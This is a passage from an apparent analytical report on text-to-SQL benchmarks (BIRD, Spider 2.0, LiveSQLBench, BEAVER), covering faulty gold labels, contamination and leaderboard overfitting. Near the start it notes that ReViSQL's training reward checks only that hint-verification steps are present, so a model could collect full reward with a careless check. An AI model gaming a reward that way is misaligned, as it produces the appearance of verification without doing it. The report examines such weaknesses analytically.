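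One adjustment lowers the reward for queries that match the gold result by luck. A program called VeriEQL checks whether the generated query and the gold query are equivalent on all databases with up to two rows per table. If they are not, the reward falls from 1 to 0.8. If VeriEQL cannot decide within 30 seconds, the reward stays at 1.

The other deals with hints that the model ignores. In a pilot analysis, Thinking Machines found that ignored hints caused 24.2% of failures. In one example, the hint defined "sodium-free" as `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. ReViSQL-BIRD has to state what each hint requires before it writes the final query, and then check the query against each hint. It loses 0.1 from its reward for each step it skips. The training program checks only that the text of each step is present, so a model could in principle earn the full reward with a careless check.

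### The same model with original and corrected labels

Zhu and colleagues scored the models on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. Training on the original BIRD split lowered the base model's accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points. Training on the corrected questions raised it by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even though the original split has almost four times as many questions.

After training on the original labels, the model used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 cases. Jin and colleagues had found the same kind of error in BIRD's gold queries and in CodeS.

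This result is easier to interpret than a low score on KaggleDBQA or EHRSQL, where the subject matter and the annotators' conventions change together. The corrected tests use the same databases as BIRD's development split and mostly the same questions, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain why the model got worse. The test's difficulty or a leak in pretraining can't explain it either, because each would affect the scores before and after training alike.

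The two runs differed in more than their labels. The run on the original labels used both reward changes, while the run on corrected labels used neither. The reward changes improve accuracy with corrected data, but with faulty data the equivalence check could reduce it, because the check lowers the reward for a correct query that happens to return the same result as a wrong gold query. This may explain some of the 7.0- and 5.0-point losses. But in an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues used the same training method on both datasets, and the corrected data still gave clearly better results on both tests.

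A bigger concern is that the same researchers worked on both the corrected training questions and the corrected tests. A model trained on their labels could learn their conventions for ties, duplicates and missing values, which the tests share. Models trained on BIRD's original labels have the same advantage on the original test. Shared conventions could account for part of the gain from corrected data, but they are a weaker explanation for the loss from the original data, since many of the corrected mistakes, such as counting a card several times, would be mistakes under any convention.

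A model can also learn harmful habits from corrected data. In the earlier version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues describe a model whose corrected training queries often used `LIKE`, which matches part of a text. When a test question called for an exact match on a card's colour, 93.8% of the model's attempts used `LIKE`, even though the hint gave the exact condition.

### Whether the public score rose

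Zhu and colleagues show that training on faulty labels made the model worse, but they do not report how the same models score on BIRD's uncorrected development set. Without those scores, readers cannot tell whether the public score rose while true accuracy fell, which would have hidden the decline.

The closest evidence is in the earlier version of the paper, which tracks a model during training. When the model trained on the original labels, its average reward rose, meaning it matched more of BIRD's training labels, while its accuracy on a corrected test fell. With corrected labels, both rose. The public score is based on the development labels rather than the training labels, so it may have behaved differently from the reward, although the development split contains many of the same kinds of error.

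Results from other teams also suggest that the public score would have gone up. Training on BIRD's original questions raised the development scores of OmniSQL and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B also improved on hospital records, so faulty labels do not always make a model worse.

Model size may explain why the two sets of results differ, though nobody has tested this directly. A model with 4 billion parameters can learn much from BIRD, even from labels that are only partly right. ReViSQL starts from far larger models, which already write many queries better than the annotators did, so they gain less from the correct labels and are harmed more by the faulty ones.

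Faulty labels can also mislead developers when they choose which checkpoint of a model to release. In the earlier version of the paper, choosing the checkpoint using corrected validation questions instead of the original ones raised accuracy on a corrected test by 8.6 points, about as much as corrected training data did. A team that trains on clean data but chooses a checkpoint using BIRD's public questions could therefore lose much of the benefit.

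The missing comparison needs no new training, only a run of the base model and the two trained models on Mini-Dev with its original labels. If the model trained on the original labels beats the base model there, that would confirm that learning BIRD's mistakes raises the public score.

### The human score and databases outside BIRD

Thinking Machines reports results for a ReViSQL model based on Kimi K2.6, a large open model. All of these results are on the version of Mini-Dev in which only the gold queries are corrected.

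| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Corrected training data | 88.55% |
| Plus both reward changes | 91.37% |
| Plus a vote among 16 attempts | 92.97% |
| Human score on BIRD's hidden test | 92.96% |

On 498 questions, one more wrong answer would have put the model below the human score. The hidden test also has uncorrected labels. If it has as many errors as Mini-Dev, even someone who always wrote correct SQL would have lost points, and the true human level is higher than 92.96%. The model's score is close to the human score, but it isn't possible to tell from the two which is better.

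Results on other benchmarks help show whether the corrected data mainly taught the researchers' own conventions. Thinking Machines reports comparing two copies of another large open model, Qwen3-235B, one trained on the original BIRD questions and one on the corrected ones. The copy trained on corrected data scored 16 points higher on the corrected BIRD test, 12 points higher on Spider 2.0-SQLite and 14 points higher on Spider 2.0-Snow.

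A different team wrote the labels for the Spider 2.0 tests, so the correctors' conventions can't be the main reason for those gains. Spider 2.0-Snow also has many faulty labels, but there is no obvious reason they would favour the model trained on corrected BIRD data. These figures compare only the two trained models, so they don't show whether training on the original BIRD labels made the model worse than its base on Spider 2.0 or only improved it less.

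ReViSQL's absolute scores on Spider 2.0 were still low. In the earlier version of the paper, a ReViSQL model based on Qwen3-235B scored 46.7% on Spider 2.0-SQLite, compared with 34.8% for GenaSQL, the best of the BIRD leaderboard systems that Zhu and colleagues tested there. ReViSQL generated 129 candidate queries per question to get that score, and with five candidates it scored 38.7%.

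## Spider 2.0 after its answers were published

ReViSQL stayed below 50% on the SQLite questions of Spider 2.0, which came out in November 2024 as a much harder successor to Spider. At first the best systems solved less than a quarter of Spider 2.0. Its makers later published the gold answers, and Jin and colleagues found faults in 62.8% of the questions they audited. By the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini had scored 90.31% on the version that runs on Snowflake's platform. It is unclear how a system can match 90% of the answers on a test with that many faults.

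### Databases and queries at company scale

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *Spider 2.0* to test the kind of SQL that data teams write at work. They took databases from sources such as Google's BigQuery and the Snowflake Marketplace, keeping those with more than 200 columns or with nested columns, which store a list or a small table in a single cell. They gathered 1,021 complex queries from tutorials and forums and kept 547.

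| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns per database | 27 | 54 | 812 |
| Words per gold query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 161.8 |
| Special functions per gold query | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The queries also come in several dialects, because each database system has its own version of SQL. About 86% of the queries use functions specific to a dialect, such as one that computes the distance between two points on a map.

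The original queries were already online, so eight annotators rewrote them to prevent leakage. They changed details such as filter values or the answer's format in 84.2% of the examples, and the meaning of the question in 42%. For instance, they changed a query about the order of page views on a shopping site to one about how often visitors click from a product list to a product page. They then wrote a question to match each rewritten query. The first reviewers found errors in 45% of the examples, the second reviewers found errors in 5%, and the team corrected them.

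The full benchmark had 632 tasks, some of which required editing a whole project of SQL files. Two simpler versions, Spider 2.0-Lite and Spider 2.0-Snow, have 547 questions each and require only a query. Spider 2.0-Lite uses BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite, while Spider 2.0-Snow uses only Snowflake. The scoring ignores extra columns, so a query passes if its result includes every column the question requires.

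### Why the first scores were close to zero

*Spider 2.0*, XLANG Lab's home page for the benchmark, contrasts GPT-4o's score of 86.6% on Spider with 10.1% on Spider 2.0. These figures appear to come from different systems. The first matches the score of DAIL-SQL, a method that asks a model for the whole query at once. The second seems to come from an agent that explores the database and runs trial queries. The drop is even larger when the same method is used on both benchmarks.

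| Method | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Lite | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 87.2% | 66.7% | 3.84% | 1.28% |
| DAIL-SQL | 86.6% | 57.4% | 5.68% | 2.20% |
| CodeS-15B | 85.4% | 59.3% | 0.73% | 0.00% |
| DIN-SQL | 85.3% | 55.9% | 1.46% | 0.00% |

CodeS-15B is an open model with 15 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned on large text-to-SQL collections. The other three methods prompt GPT-4o, except that DIN-SQL's scores on Spider and BIRD come from earlier runs with GPT-4.

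Overfitting to Spider during fine-tuning may well have hurt CodeS, but its score of zero can't show this, because the test is so hard that a model that had learned general skills from its training could also have scored zero. DIN-SQL, which involves no fine-tuning, had almost the same Spider score and also fell to zero. On Lite, CodeS answered four questions correctly and DIN-SQL eight.

Part of the fall comes from giving the model only one attempt at the query. On Snow, GPT-4o scored 2.20% with DAIL-SQL and 12.98% with Spider-Agent, the benchmark's own agent, which can look up columns, run a query and correct it after an error.

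Dialect seems to matter most to systems that can't test their queries. DAIL-SQL answered 31 questions correctly on Lite but only 12 on Snow, which moves 349 of the questions from BigQuery or SQLite to Snowflake. GPT-4o's score with the agent, which can test its queries, hardly differed between the two (13.16% and 12.98%). Lei and colleagues also gave DAIL-SQL the documentation for the functions that each question might need, but GPT-4o gained only one correct answer.

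Large schemas make it hard to find the right columns. In a sample of 300 agent runs, the researchers attributed 27.6% of the errors to wrong tables or columns and another 8.3% to faulty joins, often because the BigQuery databases do not declare foreign keys. Excluding project-editing tasks, their agent solved 10.34% of the tasks with nested columns and 27.38% of those without.

Accuracy also falls as queries get longer. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the agent at the time, answered 39.84% of the Snow questions whose gold query has fewer than 80 words, and 15.61% of those with 160 or more. Longer queries may also involve harder schemas, so length may not explain the whole difference. Even the short group is hard by Spider's standards, because the team collected only queries of more than 50 words.

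### Publishing the answers

BIRD ranks systems on a hidden test, but Spider 2.0 has no separate training and development splits. Developers therefore tune their systems on the same questions that determine their rank, which made the release of the answers matter more.

On 24 December 2024, XLANG Lab announced the release of all examples and gold answers so that teams could evaluate their own systems. The gold answers are tables of results. The lab released gold queries for only a small share of the questions. Two weeks later, it advised against supervised fine-tuning on these queries because that could make the evaluation unfair, and said the queries were meant to help with prompt design.

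The instructions in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* code repository still describe the release of gold answers as partial. *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, a May 2026 audit by the company Emergence AI, counted 1,544 gold result files and 120 gold queries for the 547 Snow questions. Many questions have several result files, because the scorer can accept more than one version of an answer. The total fits a full release better than a partial one, but doesn't prove that every question is included.

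A result table reveals less than a gold query, but it is enough for most kinds of tuning. A team can run its system, see which answers fail, and adjust the prompts until they pass. It can also use the tables for reinforcement learning, which needs only the correct result. The makers' advice mentions only gold queries and supervised fine-tuning, so it covers neither practice.

In April 2025 the makers also published the list of tables that each question requires. Entrants who use this list must declare it, and the leaderboard shows their scores without a rank. Teams must submit their method for official validation to appear on the leaderboard. An early version of the rules called for the code and a clear description. Validation can confirm that a system produces the submitted answers, but it can't show how often the team checked earlier versions of the system against the gold results.

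### The leaderboard from 2024 to 2026

The first agents reached about 24% on Snow. In April 2025, the conference talk *Spider 2.0* (Lei and Chen, 2025) still gave about 23% as the best result for Lei and Chen's own agent. Around the release of GPT-5 that summer, the investor Tunguz put the top score at 59.05%. In October, *Introducing Superalignment for Relational Databases* (Diamos and Farooqui, 2025) reported 64.35% for the company RelationalAI, ahead of the next entry at 61.24%.

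Seven months later, Native mini led with 90.31%. AT&T and RelationalAI followed with 86.28%, and ByteDance with 84.10%. The ranking cites papers for only three systems, all below 64%, so outsiders have little information to explain the higher scores.

Better language models account for some of the rise. The ReFoRCE system scored 31.26% with o1-preview and 62.89% with OpenAI's later model o3. But the scores of systems that share a model show that the software around the model matters about as much.

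| Model | In the makers' agent | In other systems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.78% | 38.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.55% | 54.84% and 63.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.78% | 38.39% and 61.43% |

These systems may explore schemas more thoroughly, revise their queries more often, or choose among more candidates, all of which would also help on a new database. A team could also build what it learned from the public answers into the surrounding software, for example as a rule about rounding or about which date column to use. Leaderboard scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement.

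On 547 questions, picking the highest-scoring of twenty equally good versions of a system would add about three points at most, so luck in choosing a version can't explain much. Fixing failures one question at a time can add more than that.

General models still score far lower without a specialised system, according to an August 2026 comparison by the vendor Interfaze. Its *Spider-2.0-Lite* reports 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Snow, a system from Paytm had already reached 82.63% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Interfaze seems to have used only part of Lite, so the difference of about 30 points is at best a rough guide.

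### What a score of 90% implies if most questions are faulty

Suppose that 62.8% of all Snow questions are faulty. The sound questions then make up 37.2% of the test and can add at most 37.2 points to a score. Native mini scored 90.31%, so at least 90.31 − 37.2 = 53.1% of all questions must be faulty ones on which it nevertheless agreed with the gold answer. That is about 85% of the faulty questions. In general, if a system's score is s and the share of faulty questions is f, the smallest possible share of matched faulty questions is

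s + f − 1.

This would be strong evidence that the system had learned the annotators' mistakes if the whole test were as faulty as the audited part, where 76 of 121 questions had faults. But those 121 are not a random sample, because they are the ones whose gold queries the makers chose to publish. Without assuming anything about the other 426 questions, Native mini can only be shown to have matched the gold answer on 23 of the 76 known faulty questions, or 30%, because the roughly 53 questions it missed could all be among those 76.

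The answers may also have changed since the audit, because XLANG Lab updated the gold queries on 29 October 2025. The lab describes that day's changes as a repair of the scoring software, and it then updated the scores of the affected systems. Nobody has published a new error rate for the updated version, which is presumably the one Native mini was tested on.

A system can still match the gold answer on some of the 76 faulty questions. Eighteen are ambiguous, and a system can match the gold answer on many of those if it happens to read the question as the annotators did. Other faults leave the result unchanged. For example, a gold query without the condition "utility patent" returns the right answer if every patent that meets the other conditions is a utility patent. In BIRD's Mini-Dev, only about half of the faulty questions needed a new gold query.

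The table shows how the minimum depends on the share of gold answers that are really wrong.

| Assumption about the 547 questions | Wrong gold answers | Least share of them that a score of 90.31% must match |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault makes the answer wrong | 62.8% | 85% |
| Ambiguous questions don't count | 47.9% | 80% |
| Half the faults matter, as in Mini-Dev | 31.5% | 69% |
| Fewer than one question in ten has a wrong answer | under 9.7% | 0% |

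If fewer than 9.7% of the gold answers are wrong, a system could score 90.31% without matching any of the wrong ones. An error rate that low would require most of the faults in the audit to be harmless or since repaired, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

A system can also match a wrong answer by making the same mistake independently. One question asks for the weather within five kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function expects the longitude first, but the annotators wrote the latitude first, which moves the point to western Ukraine. A language model that copies the numbers in the order the question gives them would make the same error. In four other questions, the gold query stops at midnight at the start of the period's last day, so it leaves out nearly all of that day. Programmers often make this mistake, and models trained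 on their code probably do too.

For seven questions, the gold queries strip quotation marks although the questions don't ask for it. A system that never saw the answers would have little reason to do the same. But the benchmark's makers published these seven gold queries to help with prompts, so a team could have learned the convention from them within the rules.

High scores like these would therefore be expected if teams had tuned their systems against the public answers. They are not evidence of misconduct by Native mini's team or any other, because the answers were published for self-evaluation and a careful team would look at the questions its system failed.

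The same arithmetic is more informative for BIRD, where the researchers have corrected the labels of the whole Mini-Dev set. Diamos and Farooqui report 93.40% on BIRD's development split for a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3, about 17 points above the best leaderboard submission. When the questions and hints are taken as written, 16% of Mini-Dev's gold queries needed correction. If the full split is similar and the corrections change the results, a system that always wrote correct SQL would score about 84%. The other nine points would have to come from matching the results of incorrect gold queries.

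### Answers that no longer match the data

Some Spider 2.0 databases are live, so a gold answer can go out of date even if the annotators made no mistake. Emergence AI examined all 32 cases in its own evaluation on Snow where the results differed from the gold answer.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 | A count of users rose from 465 to 467 |
| Snowflake works differently from BigQuery | 5 | Snowflake lacks a statistical function that the original query used |
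| The data's owner had withdrawn it | 3 | A road network was no longer available |
| The query was wrong | 4 | A query contained fixed values instead of computing them |

By this count, even a correct system could not have got 28 of the 547 questions right in spring 2026, so the highest possible score was about 95%. Native mini scored below that, and if the same problems affected its run, only about 25 of its errors had other causes. Scores from different months aren't strictly comparable, because earlier systems may have run on data closer to the original.

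None of the 32 mismatches is attributed to a faulty gold answer, which is surprising given the earlier audit. Jin and colleagues identify by number 21 of the questions they found faulty, including the one with the swapped coordinates and the seven with the missing quotation marks, and none of these is among the 32. Emergence AI doesn't state how many questions it ran, but its repaired version of the benchmark, Spider2-E, drops only the 23 questions with changed or withdrawn data and keeps the other 524, which suggests that it checked the whole set. If so, its results matched the gold answers on all 21 of those faulty questions.

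The October update may have corrected those answers, or the company may have developed its queries with the gold results at hand. Either would explain the agreement. If the answers are now correct, the 62.8% is out of date and the high scores are less suspicious. If they are still wrong, the company is very unlikely to have matched all 21 by honest error.

The company also counted 10 to 12 points of ambiguity in an average question. One question asks how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first transaction, without saying what counts as a visit or which time zone applies. If each question involved ten such choices and every choice changed the result, a system would have to agree with the annotators on 99% of the choices to get 90% of the questions right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Many of the choices probably make no difference, and the scorer accepts alternative answers to some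 questions. Still, very high scores are hard to reach without knowing the annotators' conventions, which a system could learn from the released queries or the answers.

The outdated questions can test for this. A system that queries today's data should return 467 users and be marked wrong. If it returns 465, it got the old answer from somewhere other than the database. *Spider2-E* already separates the reference queries from the result files used for scoring, and Emergence AI has added a check that rejects queries with the answer written into them. Running the top systems on the 20 outdated questions and publishing their answers to the 76 faulty ones would be far more informative than another overall score.

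## Tests built to stay unseen

Once a benchmark's answers are public, as Spider 2.0's are, readers can't tell from a score alone how much of it comes from tuning against those answers. Organisers have tried to prevent such tuning by replacing the questions regularly, running the test themselves, or using company databases that were never online.

### New databases every few months

The BIRD team launched LiveSQLBench with Google Cloud in May 2025 and calls the benchmark "contamination-free" because it keeps receiving new databases and tasks. BIRD's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) lists three releases. The team had planned 50 new databases for each, but the releases contain fewer.

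| Release | Date | Databases | Tasks | Columns per database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Lite | May 2025 | 18 | 270 | 127 |
| Base-Full v1 | September 2025 | 22 | 600 | 91 |
| Large-v1 | March 2026 | 18 | 480 | 986 |

The team builds the databases from data files that publishers update regularly. It also writes a knowledge base for each database, in which one definition can depend on others. For example, one task is to rank archaeological sites by the quality of their digital records. The model has to find the quality score's definition in the knowledge base, follow any definitions it depends on, and write the SQL. In a third of the tasks in the first release, the model has to change the database instead of querying it, and a program checks the outcome with test cases.

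LiveSQLBench's databases and questions are public. The BIRD team leaves the gold queries, the test cases and the list of relevant definitions out of the public files, but automatically sends them to anyone who emails. Like Termite's encryption, this mainly keeps out web crawlers. Some information about the answers is public anyway, because *SQL Schema Retrieval*, a dataset for testing search models, lists the tables needed for 410 of the questions.

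BIRD also describes a hidden test set for each release, which becomes the open development set for the next release. Comparing a model's open and hidden scores would be the most direct check for contamination, but the leaderboard doesn't show hidden scores separately. Its main ranking covers 870 tasks, the same number as the first two public sets combined.

The table shows some scores from March 2026. OpenHands is software that lets a model explore the database and test its queries from a command line.

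| Model | Model alone | With OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 31.1% | – |
| o3-mini | 31.1% | – |
| Kimi 2.5 | 29.9% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | – |

LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the newer MiniMax M3 at 40.2% in June 2026. All these scores predate the strongest models of late 2026.

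### Harder releases

A model can score lower on a new release because it had seen the old one or because the new one is harder. For LiveSQLBench, two older models help separate these explanations. On the first release, o3-mini solved 129 of 270 tasks, or 47.8%. Its combined score for both releases works out to 271 of 870 tasks, so it solved 142 of the 600 in the second, or 23.7%. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.6% to 20.0%.

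Both models came out before the first release, so they can't have trained on its gold queries. The drops of 24 and 23 points must come almost entirely from difficulty. This fits BIRD's description of the second release as having vaguer questions, missing and duplicate values, and more complicated links between tables.

Other renewed tests also get harder, sometimes by design. *LiveBench* (White et al., 2025), a general test of language models, adds harder versions of tasks over time so that it can still distinguish between better models. White and colleagues call it "contamination-limited", a more careful claim than BIRD's. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) turns LiveSQLBench into an interactive test, on which GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another.

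The old models could also serve as a baseline. If the score of a newer model that could have trained on the first release fell much further than o3-mini's on the second, the extra drop would suggest contamination. ConStat uses this reasoning, which requires several old models because difficulty affects each one differently.

BIRD changes some of the business rules in the knowledge bases between releases to see whether models follow the current rule. The third release could therefore also reveal memorisation, since a model that applies an old rule missing from the prompt has probably memorised it. BIRD would need to report those answers separately for readers to see this.

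### Development and hidden scores on BIRD

The original BIRD keeps one fixed test set secret, and its organisers run the submitted systems on it. In *Agentar-Scale-SQL*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) list both development and hidden-test scores for 20 systems, including their own. The table shows seven of these systems.

| System | Development | Hidden test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | 74.90% | 81.67% | +6.8 |
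| AskData + GPT-4o | 76.14% | 80.88% | +4.7 |
| LongData-SQL | 74.32% | 77.53% | +3.2 |
| CHASE-SQL + Gemini | 74.90% | 76.02% | +1.1 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 32B | 72.20% | 73.84% | +1.6 |
| OmniSQL 32B | 69.23% | 72.05% | +2.8 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.70% | 70.26% | +0.6 |
| Mean of all 20 | 72.43% | 74.79% | +2.4 |

All 20 systems scored higher on the hidden test than on the development questions. Heavy tuning on them would favor the development scores, so either its effect is small or something else outweighs it. The hidden test may be easier or have fewer faulty labels.

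Early general models showed the same pattern before anyone had much chance to tune. On BIRD's leaderboard, Claude 2 scored 42.70% on the development set and 49.02% on the hidden test, and Google's PaLM 2 scored 27.38% and 33.04%. Those development scores predate the 2023 repairs, so part of the difference may come from labels the organisers later fixed. A higher hidden score therefore does not by itself show that a team learned anything about the hidden test.

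The differences between systems are harder to explain. Agentar-Scale-SQL and CHASE-SQL have the same development score, but Agentar answered about 100 more hidden questions correctly. Even if the two systems disagreed on a fifth of the questions in each set, that swing would be more than three standard errors. It is somewhat less surprising because it is one of the largest among the 190 pairs of systems. Agentar may generalise better, or the development set's faulty labels may hide its advantage. Knowing how many versions each team submitted would help, but the leaderboard gives only scores.

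Comparisons with future systems will need care, because BIRD's November 2025 release corrected questions, hints and gold queries in the development set again.

### Learning from reported scores

A team can learn about a hidden test without seeing any of it. Suppose it submits two versions of a system, one that returns every tied row and one that returns a single row. If the single-row version scores higher, the hidden gold queries probably return one row, and the team can make its next version do the same. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) credits Blum and Hardt with showing that developers can overfit to a private test in this way. It also gives an extreme case, the ARC Prize for abstract puzzles, whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

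BIRD is much less exposed than that. It has 1,789 hidden questions, and a result can take ten days, so a team that waits for each score can get only a few dozen a year. But some teams do submit more than once. Snowflake's 32B Arctic model rose from 71.83% to 73.84%, and Databricks' model from 73.56% to 75.68%, though voting among several attempts at each question could alone explain these gains. A team can also receive more than one score per submission. Wang and colleagues report separate hidden-test results for simple, moderate and challenging questions, on three metrics.

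A second hidden set can show whether teams have used their scores to learn about the test set. The organisers of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting sabotaged AI models, kept one in addition to the test set that teams submitted to repeatedly. Teams that had learned from their scores would have done better on the test set than on the second set. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), some teams overfitted to the training data, but they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the second set. BIRD's organisers could run the same check by keeping a few hundred hidden questions out of the reported scores.

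Outsiders also can't check the labels of a hidden test set. *SALUS* (2026), a tool for auditing text-to-SQL benchmarks, estimates that 37% of BIRD's development questions have errors. For indirect evidence about the hidden labels, the paper compares the top 30 systems' rankings on the development and hidden sets. Kendall's τ between the rankings is 0.664, which means that about 83% of pairs of systems are in the same order on both. If the hidden labels were perfect and every pair too close to separate on the development set were ordered at random, τ would be about 0.41, with about 70% of pairs in the same order.

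The extra agreement could mean that the two sets share labelling errors and that systems gain from the same ones on both. But some agreement beyond chance is normal even for close pairs, because a system that leads by one point on the development set is somewhat more likely to be the better system, even if the lead isn't statistically significant. The rankings are therefore weak evidence about the hidden labels. *SALUS* has stronger evidence for its conclusion that the hidden leaderboard can't reliably order the top systems.

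### BEAVER's private warehouses

BIRD and LiveSQLBench both start from data that was already published. Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) instead built *BEAVER* from data warehouses, the large databases that organisations use for reporting. They argued that models do badly on such data partly because it has never been on the public web.

The first version of the benchmark had 93 questions about two data warehouses, one for a university's buildings and one for computer networks. The SQL came from logs of real queries, and students and database administrators wrote a question for each query. The results in the table are for models that received exactly the database tables they needed. FIBEN is a public financial benchmark.

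| Model | Spider | BIRD | FIBEN | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 32.8% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.3% | 30.4% | 15.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 23.5% | 13.1% | 0.0% |

When the models also had to work from tables chosen by a search program, they answered none of the BEAVER questions correctly.

These scores don't show that privacy was the cause. FIBEN is public, yet the models lost most of their accuracy there too.

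BEAVER's queries have about as many joins as FIBEN's (4.25 against 4.1 on average), but more than three times as many aggregations, such as counts and sums. The remaining 13-point gap between FIBEN and BEAVER could come from that added complexity, unfamiliar data, or both.

The current version is much larger. Chen and colleagues added a third warehouse, for a housing facility, which brought the total to 812 tables. Privacy rules limited them to one month of logs, which yielded 254 usable queries. To get more, they extracted 594 templates from the logs and had GPT-5.2 combine them into new queries, which experts checked. This produced another 8,874 queries. They also anonymised the data.

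The ReFoRCE system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 11.4%. Chen and colleagues contrast this with ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0, but ReFoRCE appears to have achieved that score with OpenAI's o3, on a test whose answers are public. The gap therefore reflects differences in model and difficulty, and possibly tuning.

BEAVER's own categories say more about the cause. The table gives ReFoRCE's average accuracy over seven models.

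| Type of question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple query that needs private domain knowledge | 32.0% |
| Complex query that needs none | 7.2% |
| Complex query that needs domain knowledge | 5.4% |
| Real queries from the logs | 8.2% |

Complexity evidently matters more than missing private knowledge, since the simple questions that depend on such knowledge were not among the hardest. All the questions use unfamiliar schemas, which may lower every score, but even when GPT-5.2 received the right tables, joins, columns, domain facts and a breakdown of the question, its accuracy rose only from 10.8% to 30.1%.

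BEAVER provides some evidence of overfitting to older benchmarks, in prompts rather than in training. Simple few-shot prompting, which shows the models a few examples, gave an average accuracy of 7.6%, while the more elaborate methods DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL reached 5.1% and 3.6% with the same models. Chen and colleagues blame the fixed examples in those methods, which their developers wrote for benchmarks like Spider and BIRD. Nobody has tested this by replacing the examples, but difficulty alone can't explain why methods that did well on Spider did worse than simple few-shot prompting.

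### A company's test of fifty questions

A company can also write a small test for its own database. InfoQ's *从AI 取数到智能分析* (2026) ("From AI Data Retrieval to Intelligent Analysis") reproduces a talk at the software conference QCon in which one team described doing so. In 2024, the team saw Spider scores of 85% to 91%, close to human level, and built a first system in under a week. The system searched about a million tables for the ones relevant to a question, then had a language model write the query in one step.

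On the team's own deliberately simplified test of about fifty questions, fewer than 40% of the queries returned the right result. Only 50% to 60% were valid SQL, because the model mixed in functions from other SQL dialects and invented columns. The search also often failed to rank the right table first, because many tables differed only slightly.

The drop of 45 points or more shows that a Spider score was a poor guide to how well a system would meet this company's needs, but it isn't evidence of contamination. Spider doesn't require a system to search a million tables or use the company's SQL dialects. With fifty questions, a score near 40% also has a standard error of about 7 points. The team later concluded that the test was too far from real use, and that even a high score on it would not have meant the system was safe to release.

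*BenchPress* is a tool that reduces the work of building such tests. A language model drafts questions to match SQL queries from a company's logs, and experts choose among the drafts or edit them.

### Who can check a private test, and who sees it

Outsiders can't inspect the questions or labels of a private test such as Snowflake's internal benchmark. Developers may also want outside confirmation of their results. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) describes a team whose internal benchmark mostly scored the structure of queries instead of their results, so the team also tested its method on 300 BEAVER questions. The effects on those questions were smaller, and the team considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

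That kind of check is possible because BEAVER is no longer fully private. Chen and colleagues report that 7,978 of its 9,128 queries are now public and the rest form a hidden test. Users must share their contact details on the dataset page before they can download the questions and gold queries. This hinders crawlers, but a model released from now on could have trained on most of the benchmark.

Commercial models create another route for leaks, because every question and schema goes to the company that operates the model. When BIRD's organisers run a system like Agentar-Scale-SQL, which calls Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 several times per question, Google and OpenAI receive the hidden questions but not the gold queries.

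BEAVER disclosed more of its test set to model operators. It used GPT-5.2 to draft most of the gold queries and gave GPT-5-mini parts of the gold queries to grade how well models had broken down a question. Operators often promise not to train on business customers' data, but outsiders can't verify this. GPT-5.2 got no visible advantage, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher and both models had finished training before the tests. But later models could be trained on the disclosed queries, which would make their scores unreliable. Running open models on local machines avoids this risk but leaves out many of the strongest systems.

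### Which claims anyone has tested

LiveSQLBench's claim to be free of contamination rests on its release dates and on leaving the answers out of the public files. BIRD's pages for it report no contamination check. The dates are good evidence that o3-mini had not seen the gold queries, but not that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, since it came out after the first two releases. The dates also don't show whether either model had seen the data files behind the databases, which may be older than the benchmark.

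The case for BEAVER as an unseen test rests on where its data came from, and Chen and colleagues report no test of what the models already knew. Some facts in a private database can also be public. In one of their examples, a model must work out that the "Stata building" has the key 32, and MIT's public campus map shows the Stata Center as Building 32.

The evidence that BIRD's hidden test remains unseen is its secrecy and its newly built databases. Safarzadeh and colleagues ran their paraphrase test only on development sets, and Memon and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5's memory on BIRD's training and development questions, so neither test can show whether the hidden questions have leaked. Among these unseen sets, researchers have directly tested a model's prior knowledge only on Termite, and that test covered one model's knowledge of column names.

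A benchmark can reveal contamination if some of its questions stay unpublished. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has 500 test questions that are never published and 498 public ones chosen by the same procedure. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably trained on them. With sets of this size, the gap would need to exceed about six points to rule out chance. Another 672 questions stay in reserve in case the test set leaks.

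BEAVER could support the same comparison with far more questions. If its makers chose the 1,150 hidden queries at random, a gap of about two points between the public and hidden sets would be enough to distinguish from chance for a model scoring around 11%. The gap probably needs to be larger, because many of the queries share templates. A model that had learned the templates from the public set could also do better on the hidden one, which would narrow the gap.
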